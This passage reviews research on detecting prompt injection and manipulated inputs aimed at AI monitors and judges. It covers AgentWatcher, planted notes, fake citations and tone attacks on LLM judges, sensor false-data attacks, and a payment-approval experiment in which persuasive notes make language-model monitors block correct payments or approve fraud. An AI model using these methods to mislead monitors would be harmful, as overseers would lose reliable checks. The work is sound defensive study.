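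A known-answer test uses this susceptibility as a measuring instrument. The tester gives a language model a task with a known answer, such as repeating a random word $k$, together with the suspect record $x$. If $t$ is the task and $g$ the model, the test flags the record when

$$g([t;\, x]) \neq k.$$

A planted command may divert the model from its task, so that it fails to repeat the word. The record does not influence any real decision during the test. But the test detects only text that interferes with the model's task. A fake citation gives no order, so the model can still repeat the word correctly and the citation passes. A long or confusing document may distract the model and cause a false alarm even though nobody has tampered with it. DataSentinel is a version of the test that uses a model with extra training for the task.

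Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, compared such methods with a detector of their own. Two of their benchmarks are AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools such as e-mail, and WASP, which tests agents that browse the web. Their results, rounded to whole percentages, include these:

| Defence | AgentDojo: clean tasks completed | AgentDojo: successful attacks | WASP: clean tasks completed | WASP: successful attacks |
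|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73% | 22% | 99% | 31% |
| PromptGuard (trained classifier) | 40% | 13% | 99% | 26% |
| PIGuard (trained classifier) | 71% | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (language model with a written policy) | 73% | 7% | 99% | 4% |
| DataSentinel (known-answer test) | 70% | 14% | 42% | 10% |
| AgentWatcher (rule-based review) | 71% | 1% | 99% | 2% |

These are not miss rates and false alarm rates. An attack can fail because the detector caught it or because the agent ignored it anyway, and a clean task can fail for reasons unrelated to the detector. A rough conversion is possible if an alarm always stops the task and if alarms are unrelated to whether the attack or the task would otherwise have succeeded:

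$$\text{miss rate} \approx \frac{\text{attack success with detector}}{\text{attack success without}}$$

$$\text{false alarm rate} \approx 1 - \frac{\text{clean tasks completed with detector}}{\text{clean tasks completed without}}$$

For PromptGuard on AgentDojo, this gives a miss rate of 13/22, or about 59%, and a false alarm rate of 1 − 40/73, or about 45%. For DataSentinel, the estimated miss and false alarm rates are 64% and 4% on AgentDojo, but 32% and 58% on WASP. PIGuard does fairly well on AgentDojo, with estimates of 27% and 3%, but on WASP it appears to stop more than nine in ten clean tasks. A company that had tested PIGuard only on AgentDojo would not expect so many false alarms when its agents browsed the web.

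The defences performed worse on long documents. When a model summarised government reports, 86% of planted commands succeeded without a defence. PromptGuard left that figure at 86%, and PIGuard lowered it to 80%. DataSentinel lowered it to 12%, but the quality score for summaries of clean reports fell from 0.31 to 0.07. In a task that required finding a passage in a long text, DataSentinel cut the model's success rate on clean texts from 100% to 8%, which suggests that it flagged almost every document.

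Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result for judges in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They tested 15 attacks and eight defences across 13 models, and no defence was best on all three of robustness, accuracy on clean inputs and cost. Retokenisation, which breaks words into unusual fragments before the model processes them, reduced successful attacks most but substantially harmed judgements of clean answers. Asking a language model whether an answer contained an attack gave a better balance, but required one extra model call per answer.

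### Rule-based review of the passages that mattered

Wang and colleagues propose AgentWatcher, a two-stage method that traces the action an agent is about to take back to the text that influenced it.

In the first stage, a language model processes the user's task, everything the agent has read, and the proposed action. Such a model computes attention weights, numbers that describe how strongly each token contributes to the processing of another. AgentWatcher averages the weights between each token of the outside text and the tokens of the action. Call this average $A_i$ for token $i$. Single tokens are noisy, so it computes the mean over a short window of $w$ tokens:

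$$S_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} A_{i+k}.$$

The window with the highest score marks a passage that probably influenced the action. By default, $w$ is 10, and AgentWatcher keeps the window plus the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three passages, totaling at most 630 tokens. Keeping the surrounding text helps avoid splitting a planted command in two, which can happen when a method cuts a document into fixed pieces.

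In the second stage, a monitor model reads only those passages, along with the user's task, the proposed action and a set of written rules. Some rules define an injection, such as text that tries to take control away from the original task. Others define what is harmless, such as instructions the agent needs to do what the user asked. The monitor gives brief reasons, answers yes or no, and quotes any planted text it finds. In one example, the user wanted to pay an electricity bill, and the outside text contained an order to send money elsewhere first. The monitor quoted the order and named the rules it broke, even though the agent's next step was a harmless request for a date.

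By the rough conversion above, AgentWatcher misses about 5% of attacks on AgentDojo and 6% on WASP, with false alarm rates of about 3% and close to zero, respectively. On the government reports, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 6%. Wang and colleagues also replaced the agent's model with six others, and at most 1% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against each.

The first stage, which selects passages for the monitor to read, seems to help mainly when there is a lot of text. When Wang and colleagues removed it and gave the monitor all of the outside text, attack success stayed at 1% on AgentDojo but rose from 3% to 10% on a set of long programming files. On shorter material, the written rules and the reasoning seem to provide most of the protection.

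The choice of rules affects false alarms. When a model wrote ten rules from 100 examples, the agent completed 65% of clean tasks on AgentDojo instead of 71%. When it wrote five rules about what counts as an injection and five about what does not, the agent again completed 71%, and attacks still succeeded at most 1% of the time. But exemptions can let attacks through. Wang and colleagues suggest a rule that trusts instructions in an e-mail from Alice if the user asked the agent to read Alice's e-mail. This avoids many false alarms, but it would also exempt anyone who had broken into Alice's account.

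On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark that covers shopping, software projects and daily life, AgentWatcher reduced successful attacks to zero while the agent completed 48.3% of clean tasks. The nine other defences in the comparison either let more attacks through or left the agent completing fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell harmless instructions from malicious ones in such tasks. Each check takes about eight seconds, so they propose running AgentWatcher only before risky actions, such as sending data or spending money. The figures above come from the benchmarks' standard attacks, and they tested adaptive attacks separately.

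These benchmarks test defenses for agents that carry out a user's task, which a monitor does not do. A defense adapted to monitors would look for the passages that influenced the verdict, and the error rates may not carry over.

### Training on attacked examples

Developers can also train a model on records that contain planted commands and reward it for responding correctly. This resembles the robust training of image models, but the training set contains only a sample of possible attacks, and no calculation guarantees that the sample includes the worst one.

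Training can teach the model doing the work to ignore planted commands, or teach a detector to recognise them. Wang and colleagues trained AgentWatcher's monitor on 20,000 examples, rewarding it for answering correctly and for quoting the planted text accurately. The untrained monitor already kept attack success low on most of their datasets, and training lowered it further without reducing the agent's performance on clean tasks. PromptGuard, PIGuard and DataSentinel are also trained detectors, and their uneven results in the table show that such training can transfer poorly from one kind of material to another.

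A larger model of the same design is not necessarily safer either. Subramanian tested three sizes of Kev, a family of models that pick one of several fixed options without writing any text. The note to the evaluator reversed 23% of the smallest model's correct verdicts, 32% of the middle one's and 36% of the largest one's. When he asked the models a checklist of specific questions about each answer instead of asking which answer was better, the rate fell with size, from 42% for the smallest model to 24% for the middle one and 16% for the largest.

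### Why planted commands can raise a judge's accuracy

Subramanian's most surprising result came from Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the four large text-writing judges he tested. Haiku chose the better of two answers 74.6% of the time, but its accuracy rose to 88.1% when the note supported the wrong answer.

Haiku's accuracy rose from 74.6% to 88.1% with the note, although it reversed 2.3% of the verdicts it had got right. If these figures describe the same items, Haiku kept about 72.9 of its original 74.6 percentage points and gained about 15 from items it had got wrong, so it corrected about 60% of its errors. The note contained no useful information about the question, but it was always attached to the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted it moved towards the right one. A judge that always picked the answer without a note would have scored 100% without reading anything.

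The rise therefore reflects suspicion rather than better judgement, much like the 99% detection rate in Cloudflare's experiment. Subramanian planted notes only on wrong answers. If somebody attached one to a rival's correct answer, the same suspicion would probably lower Haiku's accuracy.

The note also had little effect on the other large judges. It reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with reasoning, and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which work like Kev and cost much less to run. The note reversed less than 5% of the correct verdicts of five of them, but between 16.7% and 49.0% for the other nine. The most vulnerable of the 14, Mercury-Decide, scored highest among them on one of the accuracy benchmarks, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to resistance. The 77.3% figure came from a small text-writing model, Qwen3.5-4B,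 which suggests that the decision-model design itself does not cause the weakness.

These results come from one run with 300 items and three fixed payloads that Subramanian wrote himself. With a test of that size, even the model with no reversals could have a true rate of around 1%. More importantly, the payloads did not change in response to the judge's answers. Li and colleagues included attacks that search for effective wording by computation, in some cases using feedback from the judge. Alibaba's commercial judge resisted their standard attacks fairly well, but optimised text raised its scores substantially. They also found that a judge's robustness depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, and that reasoning models had no consistent advantage. Their models are older than Subramanian's, so newer judges may well be harder to attack, but the low figures for fixed payloads do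 not show how they would respond to an attacker who keeps trying.

### Why fake citations still work

The judges that resisted the note did much worse against fake citations. Subramanian used sets of answers from CALM, a collection for studying bias in AI judges, and counted how many verdicts changed when an answer gained a citation that added nothing to its content. About 30% of verdicts changed for every large judge, including Opus with reasoning. Not all of these changes were errors, since a wrong verdict can become right, but they show that the judges gave weight to citations that should have had none.

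Ordinary instability in verdicts does not seem to explain the result for the strongest judges. On a different set of questions, swapping the order of the two answers changed 29.3% of Haiku's verdicts but only 1.4 to 2.6% of the two reasoning judges' verdicts. Subramanian calls the results for one variety of fake citation, the quotation, unreliable. When two models checked whether the rewritten answers had kept their substance, only 6% of those with a quotation passed.

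The note and the citation had different effects because they required different things of the judges. The operator had told the judges to ignore instructions and claims about grading. The note was plainly such a claim, so the judges only had to follow that instruction to disregard it. A citation makes a claim about the subject of the answer, and the judges had been told to put factual correctness first. A judge that cannot look up the source has to guess from the text whether it exists, and in ordinary writing a cited claim is often better supported.

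A judge that resists one kind of planted text does not necessarily resist the other. The middle-sized Kev model changed only 17 to 25% of its verdicts because of fake citations, fewer than Opus did, even though the note reversed 32% of its correct verdicts and almost none of Opus's. Tone affected most large judges more than either the citations or the note. Rewriting the better answer to sound angry, fearful or sad changed 58 to 91% of their verdicts, and here the checking models confirmed that most rewrites had kept the substance. For a monitor, this matters most for block-good attacks, since a correct justification could be rejected for its tone alone.

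Asking the monitor a narrower question can make some persuasive features irrelevant. When Subramanian asked Kev which of two answers was better, its accuracy was 26 points lower if the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. When he supplied a reference answer and asked only whether the final answer matched it, the gap disappeared. Cloudflare likewise recommends asking whether a script is phishing instead of whether it is abusive in general. But a reference helps only if there is one correct answer. On questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, Kev's accuracy was 28% with a reference and 50% with the checklist. The reference must also come from outside the text under review, because an answer that supplies its own reference will always match it.

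## Can independent sources expose a manipulated input?

A second record's usefulness in exposing a forged invoice depends on how many sources the manipulator controls and how tightly the sources constrain one another. Control engineers have worked out this relationship exactly for sensors, and much of their reasoning also applies to invoices and bank accounts.

### Detecting and correcting false sensors

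Suppose five perfectly accurate thermometers measure the temperature of the water in one tank. It is 10 degrees, but someone changes two of the readings to 13. The other three still agree on 10, so a majority vote gives the right temperature and shows which two readings are false.

If someone changes four of the five readings to 13, the operator can see that something is wrong, because accurate thermometers in the same tank would agree. But the operator cannot tell whether four readings are false or only one, and a majority vote would discard the only correct reading. If someone changes all five to 13, the operator will see no disagreement.

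Five thermometers can therefore reveal up to four false readings but correct at most two. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018), in *On Redundant Observability*, prove the general rule. Let $x$ be the state, which is the list of unknown quantities, and let $z$ be the list of readings. Without noise,

$$z = Hx + a.$$

The matrix $H$ describes how each reading depends on the state. The vector $a$ contains the false amount added to each reading, which is zero for every unmanipulated sensor. For the thermometers, $x$ is a single temperature and $H$ is a column of five ones.

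A monitor can detect the presence of up to $q$ false sensors exactly when the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $q$ are removed. It can correct for up to $q$ false sensors exactly when the remaining sensors still determine the state after any $2q$ are removed. The number doubles because two different states might each explain the same readings, each with its own set of at most $q$ false sensors. Together, those sets contain at most $2q$ sensors. The readings of all the other sensors fit both states, which is impossible if those sensors determine the state.

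Lee and colleagues use the term $q$-redundant observability for the ability to do without any $q$ sensors. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applies the same requirements, $q$ for detection and $2q$ for correction, to a class of nonlinear systems. The rule resembles one for error-correcting codes, which let a computer repair corrupted data because valid messages differ from each other in many places.

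The total number of sensors can overstate how well a system is protected against false readings. With three thermometers in one tank and two in another, removing the second tank's two leaves its temperature unknown. This arrangement is therefore guaranteed to detect only one false reading and to correct none. Two matching false readings in the second tank would go unnoticed, and adding thermometers to the first tank would not change that.

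The number $q$ is also an assumption about the attacker, which the readings cannot confirm. If five thermometers read 13, 13, 13, 13 and 10, an operator who assumes that at most two are false will "correct" the 10 to 13, even if the four readings of 13 are false.

Real sensors are noisy, so their readings differ slightly even without an attack. Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, discuss three noisy sensors, one of which an attacker controls. A simple majority vote no longer works, because all three readings may differ. Their method looks for two sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, stay consistent with the estimate computed from those two. The chosen pair may include the attacked sensor, but only if its false readings barely worsen the estimate.

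### The residual test in power grids

A power grid's control centre estimates the state of the grid from meters that report, for example, how much power flows along each line. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the usual test for bad readings. The computer finds the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits all the readings together, giving more weight to more accurate meters. It then computes the residual, the part of the readings that this state does not explain, and raises an alarm if

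$$\|z - H\hat{x}\| > \tau.$$

The threshold $\tau$ sets the false alarm rate. If meter errors follow the normal distribution, engineers can calculate the threshold that gives, say, one false alarm in a hundred tests. After an alarm, many systems adjust each residual for its meter's accuracy, remove the meter with the largest adjusted residual, and fit the state again.

Suppose three equally accurate meters measure one quantity and report 13, 10 and 10. The best fit is their average, 11, so the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. The false meter, which reported 13, has the largest residual. Removing it leaves two meters that agree on 10.

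Lee and colleagues show that if noise shifts a genuine reading by at most $v$, and there are $p$ sensors, a residual larger than $\sqrt{p}\,v$ at any sensor proves that at least one reading is false. For three meters with $v = 0.5$, this threshold is about 0.87, so a residual of 2 proves that a reading is false. If every residual is below the threshold, and no more than $q$ sensors are false in a system that can detect $q$ false sensors, the error in the estimate is at most a fixed multiple of $v$. An attacker can therefore hide only a small change in the noise, and cannot hide any change this way in an exact value such as an account number, which has no noise.

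### False readings that fit another state

Now suppose all three meters report 13. The average is 13 and every residual is zero, although the true value is still 10. Liu and colleagues showed that the same thing can happen in a whole grid. Let $c$ be any change in the state, and suppose the false amounts added to the readings are

$$a = Hc.$$

These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the state really had changed by $c$. The best fit moves from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + c$, and the new residual is

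$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}.$$

The attack does not change the residual, so a lower threshold would not help. The test checks whether the readings fit some possible state of the grid, and the false readings do. Engineers already had methods for handling several bad readings that are consistent with each other, but those methods also assumed that bad readings leave large residuals.

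The attacker doesn't need to control every meter, because each part of the state affects only some of them. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker could usually set a chosen part of the estimated state to a chosen false value by changing the readings of just ten meters. As with the two tanks, having many meters does little to protect a quantity that only a few of them measure.

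The attack is still hard to carry out. The attacker needs to know how the grid is currently connected, which changes often and is normally known only to the control centre. They must also alter meters in protected places or change the readings on their way to the control centre. The calculations use a linear approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something odd that the residual test misses. Liu and colleagues therefore present their result as a weakness in the test and don't claim that an attacker could easily black out a city.

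The formula also suggests protecting some of the meters as a defence. If the attacker cannot alter those meters, $Hc$ has to be zero for them. When the protected meters are enough to determine the state, $Hc$ can be zero for them only if $c$ is zero, so any substantial false change will leave a residual. In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough to reveal that the other two are false, provided the operator knows which one to trust.

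Comparing sources does not expose a manipulated input if the forger has altered all of them. For example, a forger might send a false invoice and also break into the supplier's web portal to post the same account number. The two records would agree, and the supplier could plausibly use that account. Only a third source that the forger cannot reach would reveal a discrepancy.

### Twelve monitors and three sources

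Unlike thermometer readings, documents must be interpreted by a monitor before anyone can compare them, and a language model may be persuaded to reach the wrong verdict even when its source is correct. Zanolini's payment-approval experiment measures both problems, forged sources and persuaded monitors, in the same set of monitors.

The experiment uses invented suppliers and three sources: the invoice e-mail, the supplier's record in the company's accounting system, and the supplier's web portal. Each source contains enough information to check the proposed payment. Pairing each of four small language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 3 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B) with each source gives twelve monitors. Every monitor also receives the employee's request, the proposed payment and the agent's justification. It then approves or rejects the payment, and an unreadable answer counts as a rejection.

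A manipulated source reaches only the four monitors that read it, but a note in the justification reaches all twelve. The attacks included forged account numbers or amounts, false notices in the sources, persuasive notes in the justification, and combinations of these. Some aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one blocked. Zanolini repeated every attack on 20 payments in a pilot study and on 40 in a later confirmation study, which collected 111,752 verdicts. A monitor counted as reliably fooled by an attack if it gave the wrong verdict on at least half of the payments.

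He pre-registered both studies, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before running them. The pilot tested a theory from distributed computing, the study of systems in which many computers must cooperate even if some fail. The theory starts with a list of the sets of monitors that may fail together. If two of these sets include every monitor between them, no approval rule can be both safe (it never approves a fraud) and live (it never blocks a correct payment).

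To see why, suppose that sets $A$ and $R$ together contain all the monitors. On a correct payment, the monitors in $R$ might all wrongly reject while the rest, which are all in $A$, approve. On a fraudulent payment, those same monitors from $A$ might wrongly approve while the monitors in $R$ correctly reject. The votes are identical, so any rule must make the same decision in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

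In the pilot, two of the sets did cover all twelve monitors, and the pre-registered criteria therefore stopped the planned larger study. But when Zanolini looked at the sets, he saw that both contained monitors that attacks had fooled into blocking correct payments. No attack had fooled either set into approving a fraud, so the contradiction could not arise from this pair. He therefore replaced the single list with two, one for each direction of error. A safe and live rule then exists exactly when

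$$A \cup R \neq M$$

for every set $A$ that an attack can fool into approving a fraud and every set $R$ that an attack can fool into blocking a correct payment, where $M$ is the set of all monitors. Because he had this idea after seeing the pilot data, he ran the confirmation study to test it on new payments and new attacks.

### Why fraud stayed within one source

In both studies, the largest sets of monitors that attacks fooled into approving fraud were the four that read the invoice, the four that read the accounting record, and the four that read the portal. In 99.9% of the 3,120 attempts in the confirmation study, all the monitors that wrongly approved the fraud read the same source.

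Part of this result follows from the design, since a forged invoice cannot mislead a monitor that never sees it. The more informative part is that notes in the justification, which every monitor saw, almost never led to approval of a fraud. In the pilot, they produced one wrong approval in 4,320 verdicts. That was weak evidence, because the attacker failed so consistently that it had almost no feedback to learn from. Zanolini gave the attacker in the confirmation more detailed feedback and more time, but even with its best notes, the target monitor approved only 8.3% of the frauds used for practice.

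A claim planted in a source could persuade the monitor reading it. In the pilot, a notice claiming that the supplier's account had changed led the Qwen monitor reading that source to approve 48% of frauds, compared with 45% for Llama, 33% for Gemma and 1% for Ministral. The monitors approved these frauds even though the notice contradicted the account number in their own evidence. However, only the monitors reading that source saw the notice.

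Blocking attacks spread much further. One note in the justification could make eight to ten monitors reject correct payments, across several models and all three sources. In the confirmation, Zanolini tested 38 blocking notes aimed at one or two of the models. All 38 made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments, whichever model they were aimed at. Seventeen had the same effect on Qwen, nine on Llama, and none on Gemma's three monitors taken together, even though Gemma was the smallest of the four models.

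The difference probably comes from the task. To approve a fraud, a monitor must accept a payment that doesn't match its evidence, and a note in the justification doesn't remove the mismatch. To block a correct payment, the monitor only needs a reason for doubt, such as a claim that the supplier is under investigation, which matching numbers don't disprove. When Zanolini hid the justification from copies of the twelve monitors, no attack in that test reliably fooled any of them, and their rejection rates stayed within five percentage points of the rates without an attack.

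The monitors' instructions may also have contributed. Under the original instructions, the Llama monitor reading the accounting record approved 6 of 20 ordinary frauds while reporting that the amounts matched. Zanolini noticed this before running any attacks and told the monitors to compare the payment field by field. They then approved none of the 20. He acknowledges that this change plausibly created the clean result for fraud. Monitors with vaguer instructions might well approve fraud more often and in less predictable groups.

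### Counting sources instead of votes

If a company requires a set number of approvals from the twelve monitors, no number works against both attacks. A forged invoice can produce four wrong approvals, so the company needs to require at least five. But a blocking note that fools eight to ten monitors leaves only two to four approvals, so the company would then block a correct payment.

Zanolini instead proposes approving a payment if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different sources. The four monitors that a forged invoice fools have all read the same source, so their approvals are not enough. After a blocking note, two approvals are enough if they come from, say, an invoice reader and a portal reader. The rule needs no training data, only knowledge of which monitor reads which source.

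He chose the settings of the competing rules on half of the attacks and compared all the rules on the other half. The confirmation gave these results:

| Rule for approving a payment | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approvers have read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote, based on each monitor's past accuracy | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| At least 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
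| At least 7 of 12 approve | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0.0% | 99.3% |

At the same level of safety, the source rule blocked 6.5 percentage points fewer correct payments than the weighted vote, which was the best rule that counted votes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 9.8 points, and the result met the pre-registered minimum of five points. The advantage fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 points when Zanolini left all the attacks aimed at one model out of the tuning data, and three of the four comparisons were below five. Most of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so a company that faces few attacks should expect different rates.

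The source rule can fail when a monitor makes an unrelated mistake. If a forged invoice fools its four readers and a portal reader approves the same fraud by mistake, the approvals come from two sources and the payment goes through. This happened in about 0.1% of fraud attempts. A stricter rule requires at least two approvals to remain when all the readers of any one source are excluded. It let no frauds through but blocked 13.2% of correct payments, although Zanolini had predicted that it would raise that share by at most two percentage points.

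He also tested attackers who knew the rule. One used half of the payments to choose the most damaging of the 84 existing attacks for each rule, then tried it on the other half. The chosen attack blocked 10% of correct payments under the source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a simple majority. None of the three rules approved a fraud. Another attacker, a small language model that could change only the justification, wrote new notes aimed directly at a rule's final decision. Whether it was trying to block correct payments or get frauds approved, it changed none of the 40 test decisions under the source rule or the weighted vote. It never succeeded during practice either, so this test is weak evidence of how the rules would perform against a more capable attacker.

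### The worst-case test that failed

The source rule did well on average, but Zanolini had also predicted that some rule could survive every attack in the confirmation. That required the monitors still approving after any blocking attack to rely on more than one source. The condition held for four of the five largest sets of monitors that attacks fooled into blocking, but one note aimed at Gemma broke it.

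The note reliably fooled ten of the twelve monitors. The two exceptions were the Qwen and Gemma monitors that read the invoice. If only these two approve, the payment may be correct and the others may be reacting to the note. But the payment may also be fraudulent, because a forged invoice can make the same two monitors approve. A forged invoice would normally fool the other two invoice readers as well, but the worst-case theory allows for some of them to give the right answer by chance. No rule based only on the votes can distinguish the two cases.

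The theory treats a monitor as fooled even if an attack works on only half of its payments. Under the note aimed at Gemma, several of the ten monitors rejected 50 to 65% of correct payments, so two sources often still had an approver. This helps explain why the source rule blocked only 10% of correct payments under the attack that the rule-aware attacker chose against it. But a stronger version of the same note could make those monitors reject correct payments almost every time, and the theory does not rule this out. Zanolini followed his pre-registered criteria and reported the worst-case claim for the twelve language models as a negative result.

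The list of possible attacks is also incomplete. When he tried 18 notes from the pilot on new payments, one fooled nine monitors, a combination that no attack in the confirmation had produced. The three remaining approvers read three different sources, so this note did no harm to the source rule, but another unfamiliar note might.

### What a rule engine restored

Zanolini had planned a second version of the test with a thirteenth monitor, a rule engine, which is an ordinary program that compares the payment's fields with the accounting record. It doesn't read the justification, so nothing written there can affect its result, but a forged accounting record can still make that result wrong.

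Under the attack that had broken the condition, the rule engine approved the payment along with the two invoice readers, so the approvals came from two sources and the payment went through. With the rule engine included, the condition held for every attack in the confirmation, and the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote-counting rule. The language models can easily outvote one reliable program in a vote among thirteen, but the source rule counts that program's approval as a whole source.

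A single rule engine does not protect against every combination of attacks. If an attacker persuades all the language models to block a payment, the company blocks it even though the engine approves. Zanolini calculates that tolerating $b$ forged records when every language model has been persuaded requires $2b + 1$ monitors that cannot be persuaded, each with its own independent source. A forger who controls $b$ sources can produce $b$ approvals from these monitors, so the rule must require $b + 1$. The forger can also make $b$ of them reject a correct payment, so another $b + 1$ must remain to approve it. Tolerating one forged record therefore takes three such monitors, just as correcting one false temperature reading takes three thermometers.

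Zanolini concedes that three rule engines could replace the language models if all three sources were structured records. But in his experiment, only the accounting record is a table. The invoice is an e-mail and the portal is a web page, so something has to find the amount in the text before a program can compare it. A rule engine also cannot judge whether a contract clause is acceptable, and a payment that matches every record may still be a duplicate.

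### Stronger models make different mistakes

Zanolini then gave a sample of 340 pilot items to larger models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. He did not pre-register these runs, and the attacks in the sample had been aimed at the small models.

Opus, Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong verdict only when the source they read contained a forged account or amount. Argon did the same, except that it also blocked one correct payment because of a fake security notice. These models ignored almost all of the persuasion, but they had no way to recognise a false account number in the only record they could see, and a more capable model would have the same problem without another source.

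DeepSeek behaved more like the small models. Notes in the justification made it reject 45% of the correct payments they targeted. A notice that the account had changed made it approve 42% of frauds when it read the source containing the notice, but none of them when it read a different source.

The advantage of counting sources depends on using a mix of monitors. With Opus and Astra, any rule that required approvals from two sources but not all three made no errors on the test data, because none of the notes persuaded either model. Requiring every monitor to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because one forged record was enough to make the monitors that read it reject the payment. With DeepSeek alone, even the best rule blocked 34.5% of correct payments, because a note that persuaded the model usually did so on all three sources.

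A further set of attacks targeted Opus directly. When DeepSeek wrote the notes, none of Opus's 640 test verdicts was wrong. When Llama wrote them, Opus blocked 11 of 320 correct payments because Llama had refused to write one of the notes and its refusal accidentally ended up in the invoice e-mail. In a follow-up test, Opus rejected 30% of correct payments when the evidence contained this refusal, and none when it contained a neutral line. Opus wrote that the payment details matched but that someone seemed to have tampered with the evidence. Astra, Argon and DeepSeek rejected none of the payments in the same test.

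Opus's suspicion is reasonable, but someone could exploit it by making genuine records look tampered with. Zanolini describes a case where an attacker does this to both the invoice and the portal, while a rule engine reads an intact accounting record. The source rule blocks a payment only when both model monitors reject it, so if each independently rejects 30% of correct payments, $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91%, still go through. If every monitor had to approve, only $0.7^2$, or 49%, would. The two models' rejections might not be independent, however, especially if the models are copies of each other reacting to the same suspicious text.

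### Whether the results apply outside payments

Checking payments against records that the requester doesn't control is an old principle of accounting. Companies compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and confirm changes of bank details separately. Zanolini found that published designs for AI monitors rarely use this principle. Only one of the designs he reviewed gives different monitors different evidence.

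His percentages come from one invented payment task, one main set of instructions and mostly small models, and nobody has yet reported an independent replication. He worked alone and designed both the attacks and the defences. The pre-registration and his reporting of failed predictions make the main results more credible, but they can't show that a different attacker would do no better. For example, he spent only about $76 searching for notes to use against Opus, and an attacker who spent more might find better ones.

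The task also has a definite right answer, since the account number either matches or does not. Zanolini expects similar results for refunds, changes of address and requests for access, where a monitor can compare an action with existing records. Reviewing code is less clear-cut. He cites preprints from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which report that persuasive text can lead monitors of coding agents to approve harmful actions. If a note that every monitor reads can mislead them in this way, approvals from two sources no longer show that the action is safe.

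Real sources may also be less independent than they look. In the experiment, a forged invoice had no effect on the accounting record. In a company where a clerk updates that record from the latest invoice, one forged e-mail could put the thief's account number in both the invoice and the record. These two seemingly independent sources would then match, and both the monitors and the rule engine would approve the payment.

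## Do more monitors help when they all read the same input?

Adding a monitor is easier than adding a source of information, because a company can send an invoice e-mail it already has to a second model. The second model may resist a planted command that misleads the first, but it won't detect a forged account number in the e-mail without another record to check it against. Extra monitors add less protection the more often they miss the same manipulated inputs.

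### How correlation changes the joint miss rate

Suppose two detectors read every e-mail, and the company raises an alarm if either of them flags it. A manipulated e-mail gets through only if both detectors miss it. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their miss rates, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss e-mails independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The share of manipulated e-mails that both miss is

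$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the rate at which both detectors miss if their misses are independent, and the rest of the formula corrects for correlation between the misses. The formula is exact for any two detectors that read the same inputs, because it only rearranges the definition of correlation.

If two detectors each miss 10% of manipulated e-mails and their misses are independent, 1% of those e-mails get past both. If the misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.6$, the share rises to $0.01 + 0.6 \times 0.09 = 0.064$, or 6.4%. The second detector still lowers the miss rate from 10% to 6.4%, but a company that assumed independence would let through more than six times as many manipulated e-mails as it expected.

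Correlation between detectors lowers their combined false-alarm rate. If two detectors each flag 2% of clean e-mails, together they flag almost 4% when their false alarms are independent, but only 2.8% at $\rho = 0.6$, because they often flag the same e-mail.

### Why monitors miss the same inputs

Models trained on similar data can learn the same mistakes, and two monitors built from one base model can inherit the same blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller one. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the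 time.

Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Using two accurate models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes.

These percentages cannot be used as $\rho$ in the formula. A monitor that only approves or blocks has one wrong verdict available for each input, so two monitors that both err always agree on the wrong verdict. For them it matters whether the errors fall on the same inputs more often than chance predicts. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure of this called error consistency:

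$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. For the two detectors with 10% miss rates, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. At $\rho = 0.6$, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 92.8%, which gives $k = 0.6$. $k$ and $\rho$ are always equal when the detectors have equal miss rates.

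Using an extended version of this measure, Goel and colleagues report that leading models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without a reference solution. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

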